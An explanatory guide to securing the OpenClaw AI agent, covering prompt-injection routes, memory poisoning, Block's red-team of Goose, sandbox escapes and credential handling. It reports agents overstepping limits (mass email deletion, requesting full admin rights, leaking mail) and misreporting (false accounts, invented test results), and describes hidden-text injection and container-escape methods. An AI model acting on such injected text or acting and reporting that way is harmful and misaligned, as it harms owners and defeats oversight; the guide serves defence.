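Summer Yue's agent deleted more than 200 emails after losing the instruction to wait, which shows why the program itself must require approval (TechBriefly, 2026). Yue had been careful to try the agent first on a less important test inbox, where it worked well for weeks (TechBriefly, 2026). She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

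Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an agent lost its instructions when the program condensed a long session. They point out that a better model can't solve this by itself, because the instructions are no longer in the text the model reads.

A runtime check before every deletion would still have applied after the condensing, as would a mailbox permission that let the agent move messages to the bin but not erase them, or a limit of, say, twenty deletions an hour. Each of these would slow down the job Yue wanted done, which was clearing out a huge inbox. Moving mail to the bin interferes least with that job, since the agent can still work through the night and the owner can recover everything in the morning.

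Yue's messages telling the agent to stop had no effect. OpenClaw's gateway queues messages for the same conversation, so an order to stop may wait behind the work it is meant to interrupt. Even when it arrives, an order sent as an ordinary message is only more text for the model to interpret.

Stopping an agent reliably requires a command that the program carries out without going through the model. The command should cancel the current task, end any running commands, and switch off timers that could restart the work. It should also work from every device that can send the agent instructions, including a phone. Stopping a task partway can leave, for example, a folder with only some of its files moved, but this is usually easier to repair than a completed mistake.

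If the stop fails, the owner can cancel the agent's access at the mail provider, which works even when nobody can reach the agent's computer. This is much easier if the agent has its own token, because the owner can cancel that token without losing their own access to the mailbox.

### Passwords and tokens

A credential determines what an outside service lets the agent do, whatever rules the operator has set on their own computer. Giving the agent a separate account is usually safest. An agent with its own email address can't read the owner's old mail, and other people can see which messages came from the agent.

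For the iPad errand, however, a separate account would be a nuisance. The receipt is in the owner's inbox, so the agent couldn't find it unless the owner forwarded it or shared a folder. A reasonable compromise is a narrow token, which might let the agent read one mailbox but not send or delete anything there. A short-lived token also limits the damage from theft, because it stops working after perhaps an hour. But some services offer only full access, and an expired token can interrupt an overnight task.

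A person should choose an agent's permissions. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing but tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic reviewer caught the mismatch.

OpenClaw's configuration files used to contain many credentials in plain text, but an operator can now replace them with references. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets management*, each reference points to the place where a secret is stored, such as a password manager or a protected file. The gateway fetches the secret when it starts and keeps it in memory. It can then pass a GitHub token to the separate program that connects to GitHub, so the model can open a pull request through that program without the token appearing in its prompt.

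Secrets should stay out of prompts because the prompt may go to an outside company and a model can repeat anything it has read. They should also stay out of logs. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw had written Telegram bot tokens into its debugging logs.

In OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, references were optional for each credential, and plain-text passwords still worked. An agent with file or shell tools could also read old copies of passwords left in backups or earlier configuration files. References didn't cover credentials that the program renews automatically, including many short-lived tokens. OpenClaw recommends protecting those with a container, separate operating-system permissions or a credential proxy, which runs outside the agent's reach and adds the token to each request.

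TechSpot reports that OpenClaw 2.0 masks credentials so that they never enter the chat history or the model's context, and that operators can connect the password manager 1Password. The default protection is weaker because the new local store for secrets isn't encrypted on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register.

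Encrypting the store would protect the secrets if someone stole the laptop's disk or copied a backup, but it would do much less against a hijacked agent. The gateway has to unlock the store to work, and a command outside a sandbox runs with the same user's privileges, so it could probably find the key too. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend decrypting a secret only for the command that needs it, which at least means fewer programs see it. A password manager that asks the owner before each use is safer still, but the agent can't use the password when the owner isn't available to approve it.

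### Records of what the agent did

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers said they required approval or warnings before their agents took risky actions, but only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did. An agent's own account is a poor substitute for a log. Zhong and colleagues examined harmful cases and, where they knew how the agent had reacted, found that it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results.

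A useful record includes who made the request, which tool the model called and with what arguments, which rule or person allowed the call, and what happened. It should also list the outside content the model had just read, because otherwise an investigator who finds a strange command may never trace it to the email that caused it. For shell commands, the record should include the files that changed, since an investigator can't tell what a malicious package did from the text of the build command.

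The log should be stored where the agent can't write to it, because an attacker who controls the agent's shell could otherwise delete the evidence. OpenClaw now supports OpenTelemetry and Prometheus, two widely used monitoring systems that can collect records and measurements on another computer.

Logging places almost no limits on what the agent can do, but it creates a privacy risk. A full log of a personal agent's work contains much of its owner's correspondence, so it needs to be protected and eventually deleted on a set date. Someone also has to read it, and few people will do that every evening. Alerts about a changed permission, a newly paired device or a sudden burst of deletions are more realistic for someone running an agent at home. Zhong and colleagues found that nearly one in five users noticed the harm late or not at all, among the cases where this could be determined.

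## Hostile text that the agent reads

Narrow permissions and approval prompts limit what a manipulated model can do, but they don't stop a stranger from manipulating it with an email. Maintainers can't fix that weakness the way they fixed the login flaws, because it comes from how language models process text.

### One stream of text

Maintainers could fix the Telegram adapter because Telegram supplies each account's permanent number in a separate field. Message text can't change that number, so the check works whatever a message contains.

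A language model has no equivalent field. The runtime joins the operator's request, the memory files and the stranger's email into one sequence of tokens. The tags that OpenClaw puts around outside content are also tokens, and the model has only learned to take them into account. An attacker can write text that imitates the tags or argues against them.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an attack on databases (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). If a website pastes whatever a visitor enters as their name into a database command, the visitor can write part of the command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. No language model separates instructions from other text this reliably. Developers can instruct a model to ignore orders in emails, and training can make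 it more likely to follow that instruction, but these measures only make attacks less likely to work.

Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which people trick a model into breaking its maker's rules. Developers who confuse the two may dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model's maker, even though their own users are the ones who lose data.

### Three routes into the prompt

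On the direct route, the attacker messages the agent. An allowlist of senders mostly closes this route for an agent with one user.

In an indirect attack, the hostile text is in something the agent fetches, like the fake delivery notice. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated such an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Willison reported that a web page posing as a technical guide contained instructions in type one pixel high. They led the model to collect passwords and code from the user's files, then send them out by opening a malicious website in a browser. *ASTELD* adds that hostile text can arrive in a tool's output, which the agent tends to treat as authoritative, or in a post that many agents read at once.

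In a delayed attack, hostile text gets the agent to write an instruction into its own memory. The agent may do nothing harmful that day, and the owner may delete the email that contained the text. Weeks later, the runtime loads the memory file into a new prompt, with the attacker's instruction listed among the owner's preferences. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests this on OpenClaw and Claude Code. It asks the agent to adopt a new working habit, removes the text that made the request, and checks in a fresh session whether the habit affects later work.

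*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the two stages of the delayed route separately, on four models. In the first, OpenClaw came across hostile text in files and web pages while doing ordinary tasks, and in 65.7% of cases the text got into its lasting files or led it to install a malicious skill. In the second, the researchers planted the text in the lasting files beforehand, and OpenClaw carried out the harmful action in 69.2% of cases.

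These rates are high because the team kept only attacks that had already worked in a trial on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the four models. About 20% of the generated attacks that aimed to write to the files passed this trial, as did 46% of those that started from planted text. The team did not use the other three models to select attacks, but the file-writing attacks still succeeded against them in 55% to 65% of cases.

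Attempts to plant hostile text in OpenClaw's files succeeded most often with SOUL.md, the personality file (71%). Once planted, the text was most effective in AGENTS.md, which holds the agent's working instructions (78%). A runtime could therefore require the owner's approval for any change to those two files. Requiring approval for every change to MEMORY.md would be more annoying, because the agent writes there whenever it learns something.

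### Block's attack on its own agent

*How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes how Block's security team tried to break into colleagues' laptops through Goose, the company's open-source agent.

The team sent calendar invitations from outside the company containing instructions in zero-width characters, which a model can read but a person can't see. If an employee asked Goose about the day's meetings, the model would read hidden instructions to download and run a program disguised as an update. The team sent about 50 invitations a day for roughly five days without success. Employees used many different models, so wording that worked on one could fail on another, and an update to the calendar tool often made it fetch the wrong dates.

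The team then switched to *recipes*, shareable files of instructions that Goose added to its base instructions, which gave the team more influence over the model. Attendees at a staged meeting ran a poisoned recipe, but a typo in the hidden text stopped the download. Finally, the team sent Goose's developers a recipe with an invented bug report about Arabic text. An employee ran it while investigating, and the program started. Block's monitoring staff noticed and isolated the affected environment.

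The five days without a hit are weak evidence about Goose's defences, since the attack failed partly because a tool was broken. The successful attack also depended on a person choosing to run the recipe. Block has since made Goose display a recipe's instructions and strip out zero-width characters, and has set employees' calendars to hide invitations from unknown outsiders until the employees respond. Stripping those characters blocks only one of many ways to hide text, and wouldn't have removed the white text in the fake delivery notice.

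### The lethal trifecta

To prevent data theft, Willison advises users never to let an agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The rule doesn't depend on recognising hostile text.

If the agent in the iPad errand can search the owner's inbox, open web pages and send WhatsApp messages, it has all three elements even without a shell. The inbox alone provides two of them, because it holds private messages and anyone can send messages to it.

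To remove the private data, the owner could give the agent its own mailbox and forward the receipt there. If a hostile email reached that mailbox, the receipt would be the only mail there to steal. But the owner would have to do half the errand by hand, and the agent would still have private data in its memory and stored passwords.

An agent that handles receipts from a shop could be shielded from untrusted content. A mail rule would copy verified messages from the shop into a folder, and the agent would be able to read only that folder and unable to browse the web. This wouldn't work for an agent whose job is to answer mail from strangers.

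The least disruptive fix here is to remove the agent's ways of sending data to an attacker. The agent could write a draft for the owner to send, or the program could let it send messages only to the brother. The agent would still have to lose web browsing, because it can put stolen data into a web address and open it. Messages to the brother should also contain no links, since a link can carry data to an attacker when someone clicks it.

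An unrestricted shell would undo any of these changes. Partial limits can also leave gaps. Anthropic restricted one of Claude's web tools to opening addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and Willison describes how a researcher used this to get around the restriction. A malicious site could offer a series of nested links, and the links the agent chose revealed the data to the site.

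The rule also covers only data theft. An email can get the agent to delete the inbox even if the agent can't send anything, so the agent still needs limits on deletion.

OpenClaw's security audit could warn about the trifecta. Most installations would trigger it, since people install OpenClaw largely to get all three elements. The warning would be more useful if it named the element the owner could most easily give up.

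### Designs that don't rely on the model's judgement

A runtime can also keep the three elements but control how untrusted text influences actions.

In one design, a separate model without tools reads the untrusted text. In the iPad errand, this reader opens the emails and returns only the name of an iPad, which the program checks against a list of real iPads. The model that controls the tools never receives the emails. A hostile email could make the reader return the wrong iPad, but it couldn't order a download. But if the reader returned a free-form summary, the summary could carry the hostile instruction to the model that controls the tools.

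Another design tracks where each piece of data came from. The program labels the email's contents and everything derived from them as untrusted, then refuses to use labelled data as a command or a recipient's address. The labels should also stay attached when the agent writes to memory, which would make it harder for hostile text saved there to affect the agent later. In long sessions, though, the labels spread to almost all the agent's data, and the program must either block useful work or keep asking the owner for approval.

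A runtime can also lock the plan before the model reads any outside text. The model lists the steps from the owner's request alone: search for the receipt, extract the iPad's name, and send it to the brother. Text in the email can then change the name but can't add a step. This works badly when the right next step depends on what the agent finds, as in "deal with whatever my landlord wants".

Willison notes that published designs of this kind help developers who build a whole application, but not users who combine tools from different sources. OpenClaw's maintainers control the runtime, so they could build such a mode for common tasks, but they couldn't apply it to everything people ask the agent to do.

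Hardened relatives of OpenClaw give some idea of what tighter protection costs. Li, Hu and colleagues ran the same cases on several agents with their default settings, and counted how often each agent also finished the user's task:

| Agent | Let hostile text into its files or skills | Tasks finished | Acted on planted text | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 78.5% | 69.2% | 72.9% |
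| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 74.0% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 72.2% | 35.8% | 61.0% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 52.8% | 10.5% | 50.2% |

The figures are averages over four models, or three for NemoClaw. SeClaw stopped most attacks but finished about a third fewer tasks than OpenClaw. Some of its apparent safety could come from giving up before it reached the hostile text. ZeroClaw seems to strike a better balance between safety and task completion, although with DeepSeek V4 Pro it still let hostile text in 63% of the time. Because the comparison covers whole programs, it can't show which protection was responsible for the difference.

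### Attackers who keep trying

Filters are meant to recognise hostile text before the model acts on it. Zheng and colleagues found that attackers can evade OpenClaw's keyword-based protections by rewording the text. Vendors of more elaborate filters often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 emails would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

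Training models to resist hostile text looks very effective against a fixed attack. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares recent open-weight models. Reflection planted one message in emails and other tool results, posing as the user and asking for something like a security code. The attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, 3% to 4% against Reflection's own model, Beam, and 43% to 45% against Inkling 1T. A short instruction to treat tool results as data cut the attack's success rates against Inkling to 1.1% and 4.6%, without reducing the share of tasks Inkling finished when there was no attack.

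The result suggests that projects should add such an instruction, which any project can do in an afternoon. But the attackers in that test never changed their wording. Li, Hu and colleagues found that at most 1% of the attacks in two older collections of fixed tests succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while more than 60% of the attacks the researchers newly generated against OpenClaw's files did.

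Reflection also hired Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them. Gray Swan's automated attacker revised its text over as many as 200 attempts per scenario, and some of the testing ran inside OpenClaw. Across four areas of testing, including indirect injection, single attempts on Beam rarely worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios.

Repeated attempts had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have reached that level, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. Safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted programming environment,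 all 200 attempts failed.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on that generation of models succeeded 0.41% of the time in programming tests, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. A personal agent that reads email and controls a browser is more exposed than one confined to code, so its owner shouldn't assume the same rate.

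*ECLIPSE* (2026) reports that, in tests inside OpenClaw, an attack designed to improve itself succeeded 68.5% of the time, and 61.7% of the time when a defence was running.

A project should therefore recommend models that resist hostile text and add the instruction about tool results, but it should set its other limits on the assumption that a determined attacker will eventually succeed. An attacker can easily send another email after a failed attempt, and the agent may read it while its owner is asleep.

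### What 113 successful attacks measured

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* mostly tested whether an agent would carry out a risky instruction that the tester gave it directly. Of 205 attacks on QClaw, Tencent's version of OpenClaw, 113 (55.1%) succeeded, but this is not a success rate for prompt injection. The study sets no formal rule for success, and some of its successes were mild. In one, an agent ran four commands that each printed a test word.

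| Agent | Model | Successes out of 205 |
|---|---|---|
| QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 |
| AutoClaw | GLM-4.6V | 102 |
| KimiClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 84 |
| ArkClaw | Not stated | 61 |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 50 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 |
| MaxClaw | Not stated | 33 |

QClaw complied with all 14 requests to gather information about the computer and its network. An owner might make many of these requests when the Wi-Fi fails, so an agent that refused them would score as safer but be less useful. QClaw's compliance with 12 of 15 attempts to send data out is harder to excuse.

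The table is most useful for comparing programs that share a model. With Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw carried out 50 of the instructions and KimiClaw carried out 84, so the program around the model made a large difference. The study also describes a true injection against KimiClaw, in which comments in a code file diverted the agent from reviewing the file.

### Is it a vulnerability?

OpenClaw has a good practical reason for closing reports that show only prompt injection. A researcher can write a new hostile email every day that really does demonstrate prompt injection but gives maintainers nothing to repair. If volunteers had to treat each one as a separate vulnerability, they would have less time for flaws they can fix.

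OpenClaw's advice to assume that attackers can manipulate the model is honest, but it doesn't indicate how likely an attack is to work. In Reflection's tests, attacks worked anywhere from almost never to nearly half the time depending on the model, and operators choose which model to use. OpenClaw's advisories don't cover this difference between models, although it could matter more than most of the flaws they list.

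Willison noted in November 2025 that Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity as "known issues". Researchers couldn't earn a reward for reporting them again, but users could see that Google knew about the problems and was working on them.

OpenClaw could keep closing individual reports and maintain one public entry on prompt injection, with success rates for popular models under the default settings and a hardened configuration. Maintainers could turn the best closed reports into test cases. Fixed tests become outdated, so the maintainers would also need new attacks, but Li, Hu and colleagues generated working ones for less than ten cents each. Running the tests on every model would cost more, but might be a good use of the companies' donations. Publishing the rates would give the maintainers a reason to improve the defaults, because operators could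 see whether each release had made the agent harder to hijack.

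## Isolating the agent from the rest of the computer

If an attacker can sometimes take control of the model, the operator needs limits that hold regardless of what the model outputs. A *sandbox* is an environment that confines a program's access to files, the network and other programs. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the *host*, the computer they run on. Sharing more gives an attacker more ways to try to escape.

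The most important shared part is usually the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. To open a file or a network connection, a program must send the kernel a request known as a system call. A flaw in the code that handles these calls can give a program control of the whole machine.

### From a separate account to a separate computer

| Level | Shared with the host | What an escape requires | What the user gives up |
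|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Kernel, network, installed programs, files open to every account | A kernel flaw or a careless file permission | Easy sharing of their own files with the agent |
| Container | Kernel, and any folders the operator passes in | A flaw in the kernel or the container software, or a loose setting | Simple installation, and the agent's use of desktop programs |
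| Container with a stricter kernel interface | A small part of the kernel | A flaw in the program that guards the kernel, and often a kernel flaw too | Some speed, and programs that need unusual system calls |
| WebAssembly | Only the functions the host program offers | A flaw in the WebAssembly runtime, or an overly generous function | The shell and most existing programs |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, and the program that simulates a computer | A flaw in that program, usually after taking over the virtual machine's own kernel | Memory, disk space and startup time |
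| Separate computer | The local network and online accounts | An attack over the network, or a stolen credential | Money, and time to maintain a second machine |

gVisor, the best-known example of the third level, puts a program between the container and the kernel. This program answers most system calls itself and passes only a few to the kernel. WebAssembly is a compact code format first made for web browsers. WebAssembly code can't make system calls, so it can do only what the host program's functions allow.

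The order of these levels is therefore only approximate. WebAssembly can confine a single add-on more tightly than a virtual machine would, but an agent that needs a shell can't run in it. Operators can also combine levels. On Macs and Windows PCs, Docker runs its Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so an attacker who breaks out of the container still has to escape the virtual machine, though a shared folder can let them reach files on the host without doing so.

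### Five sandboxes compared

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products for running untrusted code, using default settings on one Linux server. Daytona uses ordinary containers run by runc, the same engine Docker uses. The others are gVisor and three products based on small virtual machines. The study didn't cover user accounts, WebAssembly or separate computers, so their places in the order are based on how they work, not on measurements.

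| Product | Type | Risky kernel features within reach (of 14) | Host details leaked (of 28) | Escape flaws published, May 2024 to May 2026 | Engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Stricter container | 5 | 2 | 0 | Current |
| E2B, self-hosted | Virtual machine | 7 | 0 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | Virtual machine | 11 | 0 | 0 | Current |
| Daytona | Container | 11 | 10 | 4 | Current |
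| arrakis | Virtual machine | 12 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged for 471 days |

The first column of numbers counts features that past attacks on Linux have used. Daytona and microsandbox both have 11, but Daytona's result is worse because the features in its containers belong to the host's kernel. In microsandbox's virtual machines, they mostly belong to the virtual machine's own kernel, so an attacker who exploits one still has to escape the virtual machine.

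Daytona's isolation is also weaker than an ordinary container's. It starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off Docker's usual filter on system calls, and an operator can't turn the filter back on without changing Daytona's code.

gVisor and microsandbox both have zero listed escape flaws, but the two counts aren't equally strong evidence of security. gVisor's developers continuously test it with malformed input and publish the results. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no such testing of the engine inside microsandbox and no independent study of it, so its zero may only mean that few people have looked for flaws. A small attack surface also doesn't guarantee that the remaining code is sound. E2B's engine, Firecracker, is limited to 55 system calls, the tightest filter in the set, yet it had two escape flaws in 2026, though neither came with a demonstrated takeover of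 the host.

The engines' developers almost always released a fix by the day they announced a flaw. The long delays came from products that bundled an old engine and never updated it. arrakis had missed 12 releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. A virtual machine is in principle a stronger boundary than a container, but a well-maintained gVisor is probably a better choice than a neglected virtual machine.

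OpenClaw's default sandbox uses whatever copy of Docker is on the computer, so its security depends partly on that copy. In November 2025, the developers of runc, the program Docker uses to run containers, fixed three flaws that could let code escape a container. Ubuntu's developers declined to add the fixes to the standard runc package in Ubuntu 24.04, calling the change too intrusive. Operators who install Docker from Ubuntu's archive may therefore not get the fixes, which are included in the version on Docker's own site.

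### OpenClaw's containers

When an operator turns the sandbox on, the gateway stays on the host and sends the agent's commands and file operations into a container. This limits the damage a command can do, but not the damage from a flaw in the gateway or a plugin, since both run outside the container.

Docker's settings determine which of the host's folders appear inside a container, which network it joins, and which security profiles (rules about what the kernel should refuse) apply to it. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw passed these settings to Docker without checking them, on the assumption that they came from the operator. A malicious plugin or an agent session with write access to the configuration could also supply them, so code that the container was meant to confine could influence how the container was built.

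The most damaging request was for the Docker socket, the file programs use to send commands to Docker. An agent with the socket in its container could have Docker start a second container with full privileges and the host's entire disk attached. Other requests could connect the container to the host's network or disable the security profiles.

In February 2026, maintainers added a module that checks the requested folders before the container starts. It rejects system folders, the Docker socket, and any folder that contains the socket. It resolves links before checking, so a link with a harmless-looking name can't get a forbidden location past the check.

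A list of forbidden folders protects only the folders on it. The list that Suwansathit and colleagues describe blocked the administrator's home folder but not ordinary users' home folders, where people keep their most private files. It would be safer to share only one working folder with the agent and require the operator to add any others from outside the agent. This would occasionally be inconvenient, for example when a task needs a file from the downloads folder.

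### Checking a path, then using it

On 22 April 2026, the security company Cyera reported four more flaws. According to Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*, maintainers merged fixes for all four the next day. The fixes are in version 2026.4.22.

Two of the flaws were in the code that connects OpenClaw to OpenShell, Nvidia's sandbox software, which operators can use instead of plain Docker containers. Cyera scored the worst of them 9.6 out of 10. OpenClaw checked that a file's path was inside the permitted folder and then wrote to the path in a separate step. An attack could go like this:

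1. Code in the sandbox asks OpenClaw to save a file as *notes/today.txt*.
2. OpenClaw checks the path. At this moment *notes* is an ordinary folder inside the permitted area, so the request passes.
3. The attacker replaces *notes* with a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another location. It might lead to the folder of programs that start when the user logs in.
4. OpenClaw writes to *notes/today.txt*. The operating system follows the link, and the attacker's file lands outside the sandbox.

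Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The gap between the second and fourth steps may be very short, but an attacker's code can keep trying. A matching flaw in reading files, scored 7.7, could return the contents of a file outside the permitted folder, such as a list of passwords.

For reads, the repaired code opens the file and then checks the file it has opened, so changing which file the name points to afterwards makes no difference. For writes, it refuses unsafe links and uses functions that can't write outside the permitted folder.

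Published severity scores for the write flaw vary widely. OpenClaw's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), gives it 5.3 under one version of the CVSS scoring system and 6.0 under a newer one. OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) gives it 8.4. The advisory rates the attack as difficult and counts no harm beyond the vulnerable program, while the CVE record rates it as easy and counts harm to other systems. The advisory seems right about the difficulty, because any single attempt at the race is likely to fail, but the CVE record seems right to count harm to other systems, because the purpose of the attack is to write to the host.

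The third flaw, scored 8.8, was in the check on shell commands. A *heredoc* is a block of text inside a command. Unless the block is marked as quoted, the shell replaces variable names in it with their values. OpenClaw's check covered only the command's text, which contained the variable's name. The shell then filled in the value, which could be a password or an access key. The flaw mattered only to operators who had set up an allowlist, since an agent with an unrestricted shell could print these values directly.

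The fourth vulnerability, scored 7.8, let a program on the same computer pass itself off as acting for the owner. The program needed a valid token, but OpenClaw relied on a label in the program's request to determine whether the sender was the owner. A program that changed the label could edit the gateway's settings or schedule new tasks. OpenClaw now identifies the sender by tokens that the server issues.

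Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) presents the flaws as parts of one attack. An attacker who gets code running inside the sandbox can use three of them to read secrets, gain the owner's powers and leave a back door. This attack is plausible and a good reason to update. Cyera also cites between 65,000 and 180,000 installations visible on the internet, but those counts don't show how many used OpenShell. Probably few did, because OpenShell is an optional alternative to a sandbox that is off by default. Without a sandbox, an attacker who can run commands can write to the host without exploiting a race condition.

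Three weeks earlier, OSV's *GHSA-cwf8-44x6-32c2* (2026) had recorded another escape through the connection to OpenShell, with a severity score of 9.6. That flaw was in the code that copies files between the sandbox and the host, and the attack also used symbolic links. The three runc flaws from November 2025 also mostly involved how a container's folders are attached. Sandboxes seem to fail most often where files are shared, so an operator can improve security a lot by sharing fewer of them.

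### OpenShell, NemoClaw and IronClaw

The races were in OpenClaw's own connecting code, so they aren't evidence against OpenShell. OpenShell's sandboxes can be containers or virtual machines, on the operator's computer or elsewhere. OpenClaw's *OpenShell* describes two ways to share files with a sandbox. In *mirror* mode, OpenClaw copies the working folder into the sandbox before every command and copies the changes back afterwards. In *remote* mode, it copies the folder in once, and the agent then works on the sandbox's copy.

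Mirror mode is slower but lets the owner see results in the usual place. It is also risky because the owner may later run a file that the agent changed. Programmers' projects often contain *hooks*, scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. A hijacked agent could add a command to a hook, and the command would run outside the sandbox when the owner triggered the hook. OpenClaw therefore does not copy Git's data or the usual hook folders. An altered build script would still be copied back, so the owner should check what changed before running anything.

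Remote mode avoids the automatic copying back, but the owner has to fetch the results. Neither mode supports a sandboxed browser, and both still run plugins on the host.

NemoClaw goes further by running OpenClaw itself inside OpenShell, so any flaw in the gateway is inside the sandbox too. According to Nvidia's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox*, NemoClaw also makes the agent's home folder read-only except for a few places, filters sensitive values out of the environment it passes in, and removes compilers and network tools that an intruder could use.

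Nvidia has handled credentials less consistently. OpenShell can keep the key for the model provider away from the agent. According to Nvidia, the agent sends its request to a local address, and OpenShell removes any credentials the agent supplied and adds the real ones. But in the April 2026 preview of NemoClaw, Nvidia described passing users' secrets into the sandbox as environment variables, where a hijacked agent could read them.

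Moving an existing agent into an early version of NemoClaw was also hard work. Joshua8 AI's *Migrating a Fully Customized OpenClaw Deployment into NVIDIA NemoClaw* describes more than three hours of it, mostly done by an AI model, before the author found that OpenShell blocked every connection to private network addresses, which home devices use. The block was there to stop a hijacked agent from attacking the owner's router or file server, but it shows how a strict sandbox can make an agent harder to set up.

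IronClaw, a relative of OpenClaw written in the programming language Rust, isolates each add-on tool. The tools run as WebAssembly and start with no permissions. A weather tool, for example, can't open a file or contact any website, including the weather service, until someone grants it access. If the service needs a key, IronClaw adds the key to the request outside the tool's code, so a malicious tool can't copy it.

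This is a better model for add-ons than OpenClaw's unconfined plugins. But developers have to write or convert each tool for WebAssembly, and the design can't stop a tool from misusing the access it has. For example, a malicious tool with permission to send mail can still send it to the wrong person.

Docker can run an agent in a virtual machine, where it has administrator rights and can install any software. A program on the host adds API keys to the agent's requests. The owner can choose to share no folders, give the agent a private copy of a project, or let it edit the original. With a private copy, the owner can safely skip many approval prompts, which may make up for some of the trouble of setting up the machine.

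### Limits on outgoing traffic

An agent in a sandbox that can contact any website can send anything it has read to any site. OpenClaw's Docker containers have no network access by default, according to OpenClaw. That is the safest setting, but it breaks ordinary tasks such as installing a package.

*Docker Sandbox*, a small third-party setup for OpenClaw, runs most tools in a container without network access. It runs web searches, page downloads and GitHub's command-line program in a second container that has network access. But if the second container can also read the project's files, a hijacked agent can still post them to GitHub.

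According to Nvidia, OpenShell's default policy blocks all outgoing traffic except what the operator allows. The rules can specify the destination and the program that may contact it, so the operator can let the mail program reach the mail provider without giving a downloaded script the same access. The operator has to work out which addresses each task needs, and if one is missing from the rules, the resulting failure can look like a fault in the agent.

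An allowlist works well for an agent that always uses the same few services, but it is much less useful for one that browses the web, because nobody can list in advance every site the agent may need. An allowlist also checks only where a request is going, and attackers can have accounts at the same services as their victims. An agent allowed to contact GitHub to update its owner's project could also post the owner's passwords on a public page there. To prevent that, the filter has to inspect the contents of each request and check which account or project it concerns.

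### A boxed agent with a full mailbox

Suppose the owner from the iPad errand follows all this advice. The agent runs in an up-to-date virtual machine with no shared folders and can contact only the model provider, WhatsApp and the mail provider. A program outside the machine adds the mail token to each request, and that token gives full access to the mailbox.

Isolation works very well against the fake delivery notice. The model follows the email's hidden instruction to download and run a script, but the download fails because the address isn't on the list of allowed addresses. Even if the email had contained the script itself, there would have been no tax returns or login keys in the isolated environment for it to steal.

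The attacker then sends another email asking the agent to forward the latest bank statement, and the agent finds it in the mailbox and sends it. Every request goes to a permitted address with a valid token, and nothing has escaped from the virtual machine. The attacker could also request a password reset at another website and have the agent forward the code, which would give the attacker access to an account that the agent was never given.

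*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that gave a stranger the text of nine emails while running on its own virtual machine.

Keeping the token outside the virtual machine stops an attacker from copying it and using it elsewhere, but it doesn't prevent misuse while the agent is running. To prevent that, the owner needs a token with fewer permissions, or a filter that lets the agent read mail but requires the owner's approval before the agent sends or deletes any. Such a filter has to parse requests in the mail provider's format, so someone has to write and maintain one for each service.

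Deleting a virtual machine removes any program the attacker installed there, but it doesn't undo changes to the mailbox. If the agent created a rule that forwards every new message to the attacker, the rule keeps working after the machine is gone. To recover, the owner also has to cancel the token, check the account's forwarding rules, and change any passwords the attacker could have reset through the mailbox.

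## Skills, plugins, dependencies and releases

Isolation also has to contain things that owners install on purpose. The ClawHub marketplace lists tens of thousands of skills, mostly by people the owner has never heard of. OpenClaw is built partly from outsiders' code, and anyone who can publish a release can deliver code to every user who updates.

### From upload to action

Suppose the owner from the iPad errand wants a skill that finds receipts in email. It reaches the agent in five steps:

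1. *Publication*: the author uploads a folder to ClawHub. It contains a file of instructions called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. In early 2026, according to Li and colleagues, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish.
2. *Scanning*: ClawHub's automated scanners examine the folder and label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.
3. *Installation*: the owner or the agent copies the folder to the computer.
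4. *Loading*: when a request seems to match the skill's description, the model reads the full instructions.
5. *Action*: the model follows the instructions, using any tools, files and accounts the agent has.

None of these steps gives the skill fewer permissions than the agent has. A receipt skill needs to search one mailbox, but an agent following its instructions can also use the shell.

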